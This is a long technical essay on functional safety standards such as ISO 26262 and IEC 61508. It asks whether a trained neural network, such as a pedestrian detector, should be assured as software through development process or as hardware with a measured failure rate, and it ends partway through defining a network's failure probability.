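# Assuring neural networks as software or as hardware with failure rates

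## Random hardware failures, systematic failures and where software stands

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its main standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has different rules for hardware and software. Engineers estimate how often a chip will fail and compare the estimate with a limit. For software, they follow a prescribed development process without estimating a failure rate, on the view that every software fault is a human mistake that better work would have avoided.

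Trained neural networks fit this division badly. A network runs as software, but its developers expect it to give some wrong answers even if they made no mistakes. Some engineers treat the network as software, so its errors are design faults that developers should prevent and find through process, review, testing and proof. Others treat it like a hardware part, with a residual failure rate that engineers should measure, bound and budget for. The choice between these approaches depends on what existing rules require of software and hardware, and why.

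### A network that detects pedestrians

A car may use a camera behind its windscreen and a neural network that marks the pedestrians in each frame, so that it can brake for them. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by writing them by hand. They collect images in which people have already marked the pedestrians, run the network on them, and let an optimisation algorithm adjust the weights repeatedly until the output comes close to those marks.

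Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) restricted their analysis in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* to networks that finish learning before the system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. The weights then stay frozen after release. Every car in the series carries the same file, and the same pixels give the same answer, apart from small differences caused by how a processor rounds and orders its operations. The finished network is a fixed program in the same sense as the code that controls the brakes.

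A trained network is a fixed program, but it has known imperfections. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a trained model typically has a nonzero error rate, even on its own test data. This is partly because no one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A developer can state partial rules (Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall), which help reject false detections but do not define a pedestrian. The training images stand in for the missing specification, but they are only a sample of what the camera will capture.

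### The two kinds of failure

ISO 26262 distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) reproduces its definitions, in which a fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail, an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an element's ability to do what its requirements demand. Machine-learning engineers use "error" more loosely for any wrong output, so the errors counted in a network's "error rate" are closer to what the standard calls failures.

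A random hardware failure is one that can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution. For example, radiation can flip a bit in the memory that holds the camera image or the weights. The design contains no mistake, and the memory may work perfectly a moment later. In *Early Detection of Functional Corner Case Bugs*, Jang, Roe and colleagues at Samsung give two typical sources of such failures, deteriorating memory cells and momentary changes in a circuit's state caused by outside influences. Nobody can predict which car will have such a failure, or when, but a failure rate is still meaningful because the frequency across a large fleet is fairly steady.

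A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors can remove. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. In the camera system, one thread might write a new frame into memory while another is still reading the old one, so that the network receives the top half of one image and the bottom half of another. This could happen once in several months and look random, but the cause is in every copy of the program. Replacing a car's control unit would therefore not help, but changing the program so that the second thread waits would remove the problem from the whole fleet.

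A failure can be rare and hard to predict and still be systematic. This matters for neural networks, whose wrong answers also look scattered and accidental. Hardware has both random and systematic failures. Jang and colleagues count bugs in a chip's circuit description as typical systematic failures, and Part 10 of the ISO standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) classes all software faults and some hardware faults as systematic.

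### ASIL and SIL

How much effort either kind of failure deserves depends on what could go wrong. At the start of a project, the manufacturer lists hazardous events and rates each one by how severe the harm would be, how likely people are to be exposed to the situation, and how well those involved could control the outcome. These ratings determine the event's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Events below A are classed as QM, for quality management, and the standard adds no safety requirements for them beyond ordinary quality management. The manufacturer attaches the ASIL to a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", and the technical requirements derived from that goal inherit it.

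ISO 26262 descends from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety-related electronics. IEC 61508 grades systems by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), and the railway standards use the same scale. ISO says it chose a different term, ASIL, mainly because IEC 61508 states the SIL in probabilistic terms, while an ASIL primarily concerns achieving systematic safety in system, hardware and software. The probabilistic targets that accompany an ASIL cover only random hardware failures.

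HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) says people use the term "ASIL" too readily and without its context. "ASIL D software" means software whose developers worked to the strictest set of requirements, not software with a known and tiny probability of failure.

### Part 5: a failure budget for hardware

Part 5 of the standard covers hardware development. Its main calculation adds up the failure rates of individual hardware parts. Engineers take these rates from reliability handbooks such as Siemens's SN 29500, or from the manufacturer's tests and field returns. The usual unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), equal to one failure in a billion hours.

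A single figure per part makes sense only if the failure rate stays constant, which it does not do over a component's whole life. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) describes the bathtub curve, on which the rate is higher at the start, when weak specimens fail, low and flat during the long middle period of service, and higher again at the end, when parts wear out. Reliability engineers often model this with a Weibull distribution, whose failure rate at time t is (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1), where η sets the time scale and k the shape. For k = 1 the rate is constant at 1/η. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring the data traffic inside vehicles, notes that ISO 26262 assumes this constant rate for its calculations. With a constant rate λ, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small, and the rates of independent parts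 can be added.

Many hardware failures do no harm because something catches them. Memory can carry extra check bits that reveal and repair a flipped bit, and a watchdog circuit can restart a processor that has stopped responding. The proportion of a part's failure rate that such mechanisms detect or control is its diagnostic coverage, in the definition of the chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*. Engineers measure it by fault injection: they cause faults on purpose and count how many the mechanism detects. What remains is λ × (1 − coverage). With figures invented for illustration, the camera's control unit might look like this:

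| Part | Failure rate | Diagnostic coverage | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 200 FIT | 99% | 2 FIT |
| Memory | 100 FIT | 97% | 3 FIT |
| Power supply | 20 FIT | 90% | 2 FIT |
| Sum | | | 7 FIT |

The real calculation excludes faults that cannot violate the safety goal and adds a term for pairs of faults, such as a broken check circuit that goes unnoticed until the memory it checks also fails. The result is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), an average probability per hour that such failures violate a given safety goal. Engineers customarily quote targets of below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, or 10 FIT and 100 FIT. The invented control unit would meet the ASIL D target with 3 FIT left for all the other hardware behind the same safety goal. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*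 (2018) describes how components share one budget in this way. Part 5 also requires a separate evaluation of the hardware architecture, so that a design cannot pass merely because its parts seldom fail.

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one event in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. A fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would still have about four such events annually. The standard is based on the assumption that random failures will happen, and it limits how often.

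This sum does not measure whether the network's answers are right. The control unit could have a failure rate of 7 FIT while correctly running a network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand.

### Part 6: graded methods for software

Part 6 covers software and contains no counterpart to the sum. ISO (2018) divides the work into phases in which developers specify the software safety requirements, design the architecture, design and write the units, verify the units, integrate them and verify the whole, and test the embedded software. It gives tables of methods for the phases, with a mark for each method at each ASIL. Two plus signs mean that the standard highly recommends the method at that level, one plus sign means that it recommends the method, and an "o" means that it makes no recommendation for or against it.

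Salay and colleagues reproduce the table on error handling from the edition then in force. Graceful degradation, in which a system drops to a reduced but safe level of service, is rated "+" at ASIL A and B and "++" at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy is rated "o" at A and B, "+" at C and "++" at D. They counted 75 such techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture.

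Where the methods in a table are numbered 1, 2, 3, developers apply all those that the standard recommends for their ASIL. Where they are labelled 1a, 1b, 1c, developers choose a suitable combination and should prefer the more strongly recommended methods. In both cases they may use an unlisted method if they can explain why it meets the requirement. This option matters for neural networks because some of the listed methods assume source code that a reviewer can read.

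According to ISO, the methods contribute to the "level of confidence" that the software complies with a requirement, but the standard never expresses this confidence as a probability. The reason is the same as for the race condition. If a failure follows deterministically from a design flaw, the flaw is either present or not, and the sensible response is to look for it and remove it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), from the neighbouring field of machine protection, goes further and holds that because software failures are systematic, measuring their probability directly is not feasible and engineers must rely on qualitative analysis instead.

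### An unequal pair of duties

A chip maker must prevent design bugs through disciplined development and show that random failures in a correctly designed chip stay within the allowed rate. A software developer has only the first duty. The common summary "hardware is assured by numbers and software by process" therefore leaves out the process that hardware also needs.

If a network were treated like a hardware part, its developers would therefore have to report how often it fails, in addition to meeting all their existing obligations. They would still have to control their data, review their design and test against requirements, because hardware engineers have to do the equivalent. Nothing in how ISO 26262 treats hardware supports using a measured error rate to excuse a network from the process requirements. The proven-in-use argument in Part 8 does let a good field record replace some development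 evidence, but it is open to software as well, so developers can use it without calling the network hardware.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) states the working assumption that made one duty enough for software. Once a component has been developed to a functional safety standard, engineers treat its systematic failures as negligible compared with its random ones. On that assumption, they can leave software out of the sum of failure rates without much harm. The assumption is at least defensible for a conventional brake controller of modest size, but not for the pedestrian network, because errors remain after careful training and the developers can usually see them in their own test results.

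That gap does not by itself show that a failure rate is the right way to fill it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* rejects the idea for software in general and for machine learning in particular. Measuring software by random failures is technically infeasible, the paper argues, and does nothing to uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. The first objection is a claim about statistics, and evidence can settle it. The second is true of any bare rate, which tells a developer how often something goes wrong and not why. It counts against replacing the search for design faults with a number. It has much less force against requiring both, which is what Part 5 already does for chips. (There is also a prior doubt about scope, since ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from what it calls functional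 insufficiencies.)

### The revision under way in late 2026

The rules described here come from the second edition, published in December 2018 and still in force. ISO marks Part 5 of that edition as "to be revised", and work on a third edition is well advanced. Comments on a second working draft of Part 5 closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO's project record. National standards bodies will next vote on the Draft International Standard in a twelve-week ballot. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) lists 14 October 2026 as the opening date, so the vote would close in early January 2027. ISO lists the same ballot date for Part 8, which contains the proven-in-use argument.

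Forecasts differ on when the third edition of ISO 26262 will be published. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted 2027, and HORIBA MIRA gave the last quarter of that year, subject to change. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028, but it also puts the draft ballot at the end of 2027, a year later than ISO's own record does, so the earlier estimates seem more reliable.

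The published scope of the draft Part 5 lists the same topics as the 2018 edition, including the evaluation of safety goal violations due to random hardware failures, so the numerical requirement on hardware seems likely to stay. Part 6 is less settled. UL listed artificial intelligence among the topics that the new edition needs to cover. Omnex reported in July 2026 that Part 6 had drawn the most comments, around 300, and that the committees still had to fill a gap on the validation of machine learning.

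## The argument for giving a neural network a failure rate

Developers expect some errors from a well-made network, and Part 6 of ISO 26262 gives them nowhere to enter those errors. Engineers in rail, aviation and the car industry have proposed to close this gap with methods from hardware, though they rarely set out every step of the reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

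1. A network developed without any mistake still gives wrong answers on some inputs.
2. Under given conditions of use, these wrong answers occur with a stable frequency.
3. The rules for software have no place for errors that developers expect to remain, while the rules for hardware do.
4. The tools that engineers use for hardware (failure rates, confidence bounds, redundancy and field records) also work for networks.

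The conclusion is that developers should assure a network by measuring its failure rate and keeping it below a limit. Premises 1 and 3 depend on definitions and the wording of standards, so they can be examined here. Later sections test premises 2 and 4, which depend on statistics and on how networks behave.

### A share of the hardware budget

One of the fullest versions of this argument is in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jens Braband of the rail company Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the German testing and certification firm TÜV Rheinland. They treat machine learning as statistical fitting, so that training a network is the same kind of task as fitting a straight line to a set of points, but with a far more complicated curve and far more data.

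Braband and Schäbe illustrate what can go wrong with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics agree across all four to at least two decimal places, but plots show that the fitted line suits only one of them. Another set follows a curve, a third contains a stray point that tilts the line, and in the last a single remote point determines the slope. They conclude that the model must have the right form, that the training data must resemble the data the model will meet in use, and that developers need ways to detect outliers and measure how well the model fits.

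Even a good fit leaves some uncertainty, because a different training sample would have produced different weights. The system's decisions will therefore include some wrong ones, and the system has a failure probability. Braband and Schäbe then turn to IEC 61508, which on their reading demands a predictable system: one whose systematic failures are so well controlled that engineers can neglect them, and whose random failures are rare enough. A network can meet this demand only in a statistical sense. They conclude that its errors add to the random dangerous failures, and that developers must set aside part of the budget for such failures to cover them. (Putzer had proposed a similar quantity, "λ_AI", in 2019, but without a concise definition, according to Braband and Schäbe.)

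The proposal still requires inspection alongside the failure rate. An assessor must see the model, check it against established theory and compare it with other models, much as assessors already do with the formulas for a train's braking curve. Braband and Schäbe call this the main part of the assessment and warn that it gets harder as models get more flexible. They consider relying on a field record instead, but say the required failure-free hours would be hard to collect.

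### The example with two classes

Braband and Schäbe work through a system that measures one number, X, for each object and sorts the objects into "left" and "right". Suppose that "left" means an obstacle on the track and "right" means a clear track. The values of X in each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with means m_L and m_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. It can make two errors, with these probabilities:

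α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), for calling an obstacle a clear track

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), for calling a clear track an obstacle

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Only the first error is dangerous, so α must fit within the safety budget, while β measures needless stops.

Developers would need the true means and standard deviations to read off α for a chosen z, but they have only estimates from a training sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence bound on its unfavourable side. They take upper bounds for both standard deviations and for m_L, and a lower bound for m_R, which widens the spread of each class and moves the two classes closer together. (Their printed formulas swap the two bounds on the means, which could make errors look rarer than they are, but their text gives the bounds correctly.) Each bound has a probability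 γ of falling on the wrong side of the true value.

A SIL 1 system that acts on demand must not fail on more than one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's half as follows:

0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The factor of 2 arises because α depends on two estimates, m_L and σ_L, and the bound on either could be wrong. The sum is cautious because it counts every case in which a bound is wrong as a system failure.

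In an invented example, the training sample contains 100 obstacles whose values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, giving upper bounds of about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation. To keep α at 0.025, the developers must then set the threshold at 2.56. With 1,000 obstacles they could set it at 2.13, and with perfect knowledge at 1.96. The higher threshold reduces availability. If the values for a clear track average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, moving the threshold from 1.96 to 2.56 raises the share of needless stops from about 0.1% to 0.7%. One attraction of the hardware approach is that scarce data leads to a more cautious system.

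Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that adding γ to α is not strictly rigorous. In ordinary statistics, γ is the share of repeated training samples whose bound would miss the true value. A given product has only one training sample, and its bound either holds or does not. Engineers can count γ as part of the failure probability only if they read it as a degree of belief, which requires a Bayesian analysis with a suitable prior. The two terms also differ in how they affect a fleet, because the errors that α covers are scattered across trains and days, while a wrong bound affects every train that carries the software.

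Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the developers know the true model, in which two bell curves define the whole problem. In a real application, someone would have to justify that assumption, and this becomes harder as the SIL rises. For SIL 4, the whole limit is 0.0001 per demand, so the same split leaves 0.000025 for α. Even with known means and standard deviations, the threshold would have to lie about 4.06 standard deviations above m_L, and neither 100 nor 1,000 examples can show whether real values follow a bell curve that far out.

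Suppose also that one obstacle in a thousand is unusual, such as a person lying between the rails, and that all such obstacles have values beyond the threshold. A training sample of 100 obstacles has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The resulting error rate of 0.001 would be ten times the whole SIL 4 limit, but the confidence bounds would not reflect it, because their formulas assume a single bell curve for all obstacles.

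The paper ends with a challenge to other researchers. They receive a set of points in a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule, and may use any learning method. They must then say what assumptions would let them give a safety argument that satisfies a standard such as IEC 61508, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can do this, Braband and Schäbe write, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unusable for safety-related work.

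For now, they suggest that operators either use a network where its errors cannot hurt anyone, or pair it with a simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. Safety then depends entirely on the checking system, so the network no longer needs a failure rate for that purpose. It is odd that the argument's strongest advocates recommend an arrangement that avoids relying on it. The arrangement is also hard to copy in a car, because a checker for the pedestrian network would need a simple and trustworthy way to tell that a person is in the road, and the lack of one is a main reason for using a network at all.

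### Functional reliability

Si, Krini and colleagues at the Baden-Württemberg Cooperative State University in Lörrach made a related proposal for the automotive field in 2021. Their paper, *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, starts from ISO 26262's reliability requirements for hardware. It proposes that future standards set a comparable benchmark, called "functional reliability", for each function of a self-driving car and use it to determine the ASIL and the safety methods.

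They do not simply apply the camera's reliability figure, because one sensor serves several tasks and several sensors share one task. They also reject the older concept of software reliability, which ignores the consequences of a failure and would count a missed pedestrian the same as a missed parking space. They reject the confidence score that a network gives each detection as well, because it reflects how well the image fits the learned function and does not match the real probability of a correct answer.

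Si and colleagues propose a measure for pedestrian detection that combines three quantities from computer vision. Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the network finds, which directly affects the risk of collision. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, and low precision leads to needless braking. The third is how closely the predicted box around a person overlaps with the correct one. Each gets a weight, and they want the weights to put safety before comfort. They would report the result separately by distance, for instance at 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. A standard could then set a minimum, which they picture as a surface that every acceptable detector must lie beyond.

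A second measure covers errors in position. Suppose the system places a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and pedestrians are on average 1 metre farther away than it predicts, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Si and colleagues calculate a 99.73% probability that the pedestrian is more than 28 metres away, so the car can plan as if the distance were 28 metres. (That figure is for a range with both an upper and a lower limit. With only a lower limit it would be 99.87%, so theirs slightly understates the probability.) The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Si and colleagues base this assumption on an investigation of one detection algorithm, YOLOv2, and say that it remains unproven for others.

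This proposal borrows less from hardware than its name suggests. A weighted mixture of recall, precision and overlap is a quality score, not a number of failures per hour, so engineers cannot add it to the failure rate of a memory chip. The proposal takes from Part 5 the idea that a standard should set a minimum figure and that developers should demonstrate it on a validation data set. This claim is more modest than Braband and Schäbe's, and it does not depend on whether the errors are random.

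### Five safety concepts

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, looked at the whole range of methods in existing standards that might apply to a neural network. Morikawa works at the Japanese software company Witz and Matsubara at Nagoya University. They identified five concepts and gave each a rough score from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: the work of a new development, the hardware cost, the difficulty, and the work after retraining. A lower total is better.

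| Concept | Clauses it draws on | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A separate safety monitor | System design: IEC 61508-2, ISO 26262-4, ISO 13849-1 | 7 |
| Redundant networks | Hardware: ISO 26262-5 | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process | Software and safety management: IEC 61508-3, ISO 26262-2 | 7 |
| Quantitative evaluation of the dangerous failure rate | Safety-related sensors: IEC TS 62998-1 | 5 |
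| Proven in use | Software and supporting processes: IEC 61508-3, ISO 26262-8, ISO 13849-1 | 5 |

The argument from redundancy draws on the hardware part of ISO 26262, which treats three or more independent faults that occur together as a "safe fault" requiring no further measures. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous wrong outputs from three or more independently built networks could be treated the same way, but they doubt whether the rate of wrong outputs would fall as it does for hardware. They add that each network might still need measures against systematic failures at the full original ASIL.

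The quantitative concept comes from a technical specification for safety sensors. A sensor's readings scatter with the weather and the surroundings, and a network's outputs do too, so Morikawa and Matsubara apply the same condition to both:

P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability that an output stays within the safe range, L is the highest permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of times per hour that the system calls on the function. For SIL 3, they quote a required P of at least 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 3 function fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so the quoted value corresponds to four calls per hour. A neural network that processes 30 camera frames per second is called 108,000 times per hour, and the formula would allow it about one dangerous output in a trillion. A formula from a sensor standard can therefore be practically impossible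 for a network to satisfy, unless engineers find a better way to decide which wrong outputs count as dangerous failures.

Morikawa and Matsubara favour combining process assessment with quantitative evaluation, though they say this only partly solves the problems. They rate the "proven in use" approach as cheap and easy, but it requires the component to stay unchanged, which rules out retraining.

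### More recent versions

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the most exact recent statement of this argument, using an example from aviation. Ganesh Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, which a neural network detects in camera images. Aviation separates hardware from software much as ISO 26262 does, but Pai expects regulators to require both a numerical limit and a level of rigour for learned components.

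Pai draws a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of lower-level failures that can lead to an unwanted event. Following recommended practice, he leaves out errors in conventional software. But he includes the network's malfunction alongside random hardware failures, with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. He calls this entry "insufficient performance" rather than a hardware failure, and acknowledges that it departs from convention.

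Pai also concedes the point that critics of the hardware approach stress most, that a fixed network is always right or always wrong on a given image. Its failure probability is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. He then treats these failures as random to derive a limit of 0.1 on the probability of missing the sign in a single image. The derivation assumes that misses in successive images are independent, which they are not. He therefore uses the random model only to set requirements, and insists that developers verify the finished network on realistic, correlated image sequences.

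In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a mailing list of safety engineers that the aviation committees drafting a joint standard were split over whether a learned model has a failure rate at all, just as opinion had been split over conventional software. A draft paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has none.

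Car companies have used similar figures more loosely. Mobileye, a supplier of camera-based driving systems, sets one mean operating time between failures (MTBF) for perception and another for driving decisions. It counts a perception error only if the error inevitably leads to a crash. This avoids the problem with 108,000 calls per hour, because a pedestrian missed in one frame and found in the next does not count. But it is then hard to judge which errors make a crash inevitable.

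*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the mean time between failures as a key benchmark so far and as easy to understand and measure. According to aeemobility's summary, *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye proposes that a system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and must also take no unreasonable risks.

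The question remains open for road vehicles, and two other works from 2025 treat it differently. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, study platoons of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control. They include "reasoning failures" of the learned components as a separate class in a probabilistic safety analysis. These failures often occur when data from the road differ from the training data, so they use a tool that detects such differences to update the analysis during operation. The network's failure rate therefore varies with current conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes the traditional approach of calculating failure rates only for random hardware failures. It leaves uncertainty in the behaviour of software, including machine learning, to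 be handled by the safety concept.

### Errors without mistakes

Morikawa and Matsubara state that a network's outputs can be wrong even if the developers carried out the whole design and implementation through a reliable process. Delseny and colleagues explain why with three errors that are inherent in learning. First, the best network of the chosen type may still differ from the true relationship between images and pedestrians. Second, the training set is only a sample, so the network that fits it best may not be the best one. Third, the optimisation algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

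The same list can also support the opposite view. Each of these errors results from a decision about the type of network, the training data or the algorithm, and developers can change all three. Suppose the pedestrian network misses people under umbrellas. An investigator finds hardly any umbrellas in the training images, the developers add more and retrain, and the misses stop. These misses fit the ISO 26262 definition of a systematic failure, which does not require carelessness. On this view, a network's errors are ordinary software failures with unusual causes, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* maintains for software in general.

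Supporters of a failure rate can reply that such explanations usually come after an error has appeared. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, engineers find it very hard to trace a wrong output to its root cause or to predict in detail what retraining will change, so they must validate the whole system again after each retraining. Adding images of umbrellas to the training data fixes one error but leaves an unknown number of others and perhaps introduces new ones. No finite collection of images covers everything that will appear in front of a camera. If every gap in the data counts as a mistake, "developed without mistakes" means "free of errors", which no team can promise.

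That reply seems right, but it shows only that errors will remain after competent work, and Braband and Schäbe also need those errors to be random. They themselves warn of "systematic flaws in the model" if developers cannot show, among other things, that the training data are representative. The 0.05 in their example covers only the errors that would occur if the model were correct, so it does not cover the case of the person between the rails.

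A network might miss one pedestrian in a thousand, including every pedestrian with an umbrella. If one pedestrian in two thousand carries an umbrella, half of the network's misses have a single removable cause. Its average miss rate of 0.1% might still meet a numerical limit with that cause left in place. A developer who reports a rate should therefore also report what the errors have in common and what the team did about it.

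### From a gap in the software rules to the hardware rules

The third premise combines two claims, that the software rules have no room for residual error and that such error belongs under the hardware rules. The first claim has good support. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current standards forbid or strongly discourage both safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour and designs with an explicit probability of failing to meet a requirement. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical methods could fill the gap in theory, but Ladkin reports that their use for safety-related software is controversial.

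The gap is a little narrower than these remarks suggest. IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards, but Braband and Schäbe point out that the entry concerns its use for correcting faults in a control system. They argue that it does not apply to a network that performs the intended function. Part 6 of ISO 26262 also allows methods it does not list, so a statistical test could be one piece of evidence in a software safety case.

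The lack of a suitable rule for software does not make the hardware rule suitable, and the numbers in Part 5 give a reason for doubt. Engineers use the ASIL D target of 10 FIT on the assumption that software adds almost nothing. If a network takes half of this budget, as in the SIL 1 example, only 5 FIT remains for the hardware. The control unit with an invented rate of 7 FIT would then fail a target it used to meet, although the unit had not changed. If the network instead gets a separate allowance on top of the 10 FIT, the total risk exceeds what the standard's users had accepted. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand could come near 5 FIT only if almost every miss were harmless, so the hardware rules, taken literally, would keep most perception networks off the road.

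Supporters have a good answer to part of this objection. A fault tree combines probabilities in the same way whatever their causes, and Pai relies on this when he gives the network an entry. Leaving the entry out is the same as setting the network's failure probability to zero, which is wrong for a network with known errors. So the calculation for the whole system needs a figure for the network, even if nobody can yet estimate it well.

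This answer justifies a number, but not deducting that number from the hardware's share. Pai separates the two in his fault tree, and Mobileye sets a separate interval for perception. With a separate entry, engineers can state openly that the network's errors are systematic and leave the hardware targets unchanged. The entry would need its own limit, which the second edition of ISO 26262 does not provide.

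## What is random about the errors of a fixed network

The second premise of the argument for a failure rate is that a network gives wrong answers with a stable frequency under given conditions of use. This requires something to vary from one use to the next. The pedestrian network's weights do not change after release, so the variation must come from elsewhere. Writers have used "random" for at least four different things, and only one of them gives the network a failure rate of its own.

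### Four meanings of "random"

Training involves chance. Developers collect one of many possible sets of images. The training program then starts from random weights and shuffles the images, using random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. Another seed or another month's images would give a network with different errors. Suppose the developers train ten networks in this way, and three miss the pedestrian in a particular image. They can estimate that their training process has about a 30% chance of producing a network that misses that pedestrian. But the manufacturer ships only one of the ten, and that network gives the same result every time it processes that image.

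The images that arrive in use are random in another sense. Nobody knows which pedestrians will step in front of a given car tomorrow, in what light and in what clothes. If the network gets some images wrong, it errs whenever one of them arrives. Across a large fleet, such images may arrive at a fairly steady rate.

The chip that runs the network can also fail at random, for instance when radiation flips a bit in a weight. The calculation in Part 5 of ISO 26262 already covers such failures, so engineers who added them to the network's own error rate would count them twice.

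Finally, a network gives each detection a confidence score that looks like a probability. The score often comes from a formula called softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs so that they are positive and add up to 1. With raw outputs of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", the score for "pedestrian" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. This calculation does not involve checking the answer against what was in the road. Delseny and colleagues warn that it is easy to make any set of numbers obey the rules of probability in this way, and that attackers can construct images that a network misclassifies with a high score.

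Developers can calibrate the scores using a separate set of labelled images, which brings them closer to the observed share of correct answers. Delseny and colleagues recommend conformal prediction, a calibration method that does not require retraining. But even a well-calibrated score describes only an object the network has detected. When the network misses a pedestrian, the car has no score that could indicate the error.

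### Two copies and two capacitors

A network's errors differ from those of a hardware part because they repeat when the input repeats. If one copy of the pedestrian network misses a pedestrian in a recorded image, a second copy given the same image will miss the pedestrian too, and both will do so again tomorrow. If the network is wrong on one image in a thousand, the chance that both copies are wrong on a randomly chosen image is also one in a thousand, not the one in a million it would be if their errors were independent.

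Now take two capacitors from one batch and put them under the same voltage at the same temperature. One may fail after 9,000 hours and the other after 60,000. The conditions were the same, but the parts differ in tiny ways that nobody measured, and they age differently. A capacitor can also fail today under a load that it carried without trouble yesterday. (A manufacturing fault could make the whole batch fail early, but this would be a systematic failure.)

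Two cars with the same network can behave differently on the road because they receive different images. Even when the cars stand side by side, their cameras have slightly different views and electronic noise changes the pixels from frame to frame, so one may detect a pedestrian that the other misses. An engineer who records both images and replays them through the network will get the same two answers each time.

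Delseny and colleagues conclude that all machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors, but this does not fit their own definitions. They define random errors as those that make repeated measurements of the same quantity differ, and systematic errors as those that give the same value whenever the experiment is repeated in the same way. By these definitions, a frozen network that misses the same pedestrian on every run has a systematic error.

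Their conclusion does fit the training process. They refer to the trade-off between bias, which is error from wrong assumptions in the learning algorithm, and variance, which is error from the algorithm's sensitivity to small changes in the training data. Variance describes how the result would differ between training sets that the developers might have drawn. Once the developers have drawn one and frozen the weights, the result no longer varies, and this network gets a fixed set of images wrong.

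Braband and Schäbe similarly reason that the learned parameters are random because they come from a sample, and that the system's later decisions must therefore be random too. They see this as a key difference from conventional software. But in their two-class example, a system with a threshold of 2.56 will classify an obstacle with a value of 2.7 as clear track every time. The error probability α depends on how often such obstacles appear on the line, so its randomness comes from the inputs. The other term in their budget, γ, comes from the draw of the training sample, so neither term describes a system that decides at random.

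Another remark in their paper describes a fixed network better. They write that if the system misclassifies a point near the boundary between two classes, it will also misclassify a set of points close to it. The images that a fixed network misclassifies fill regions in the space of possible images, and an error occurs when the car's camera records an image in one of these regions.

### A failure probability for a network and a road

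This picture leads to an exact definition. Let Q(x) be the probability that the next input is the image x. The whole distribution Q is the operational profile. Let w(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The failure probability per input is then

p = Σ Q(x) w(x)

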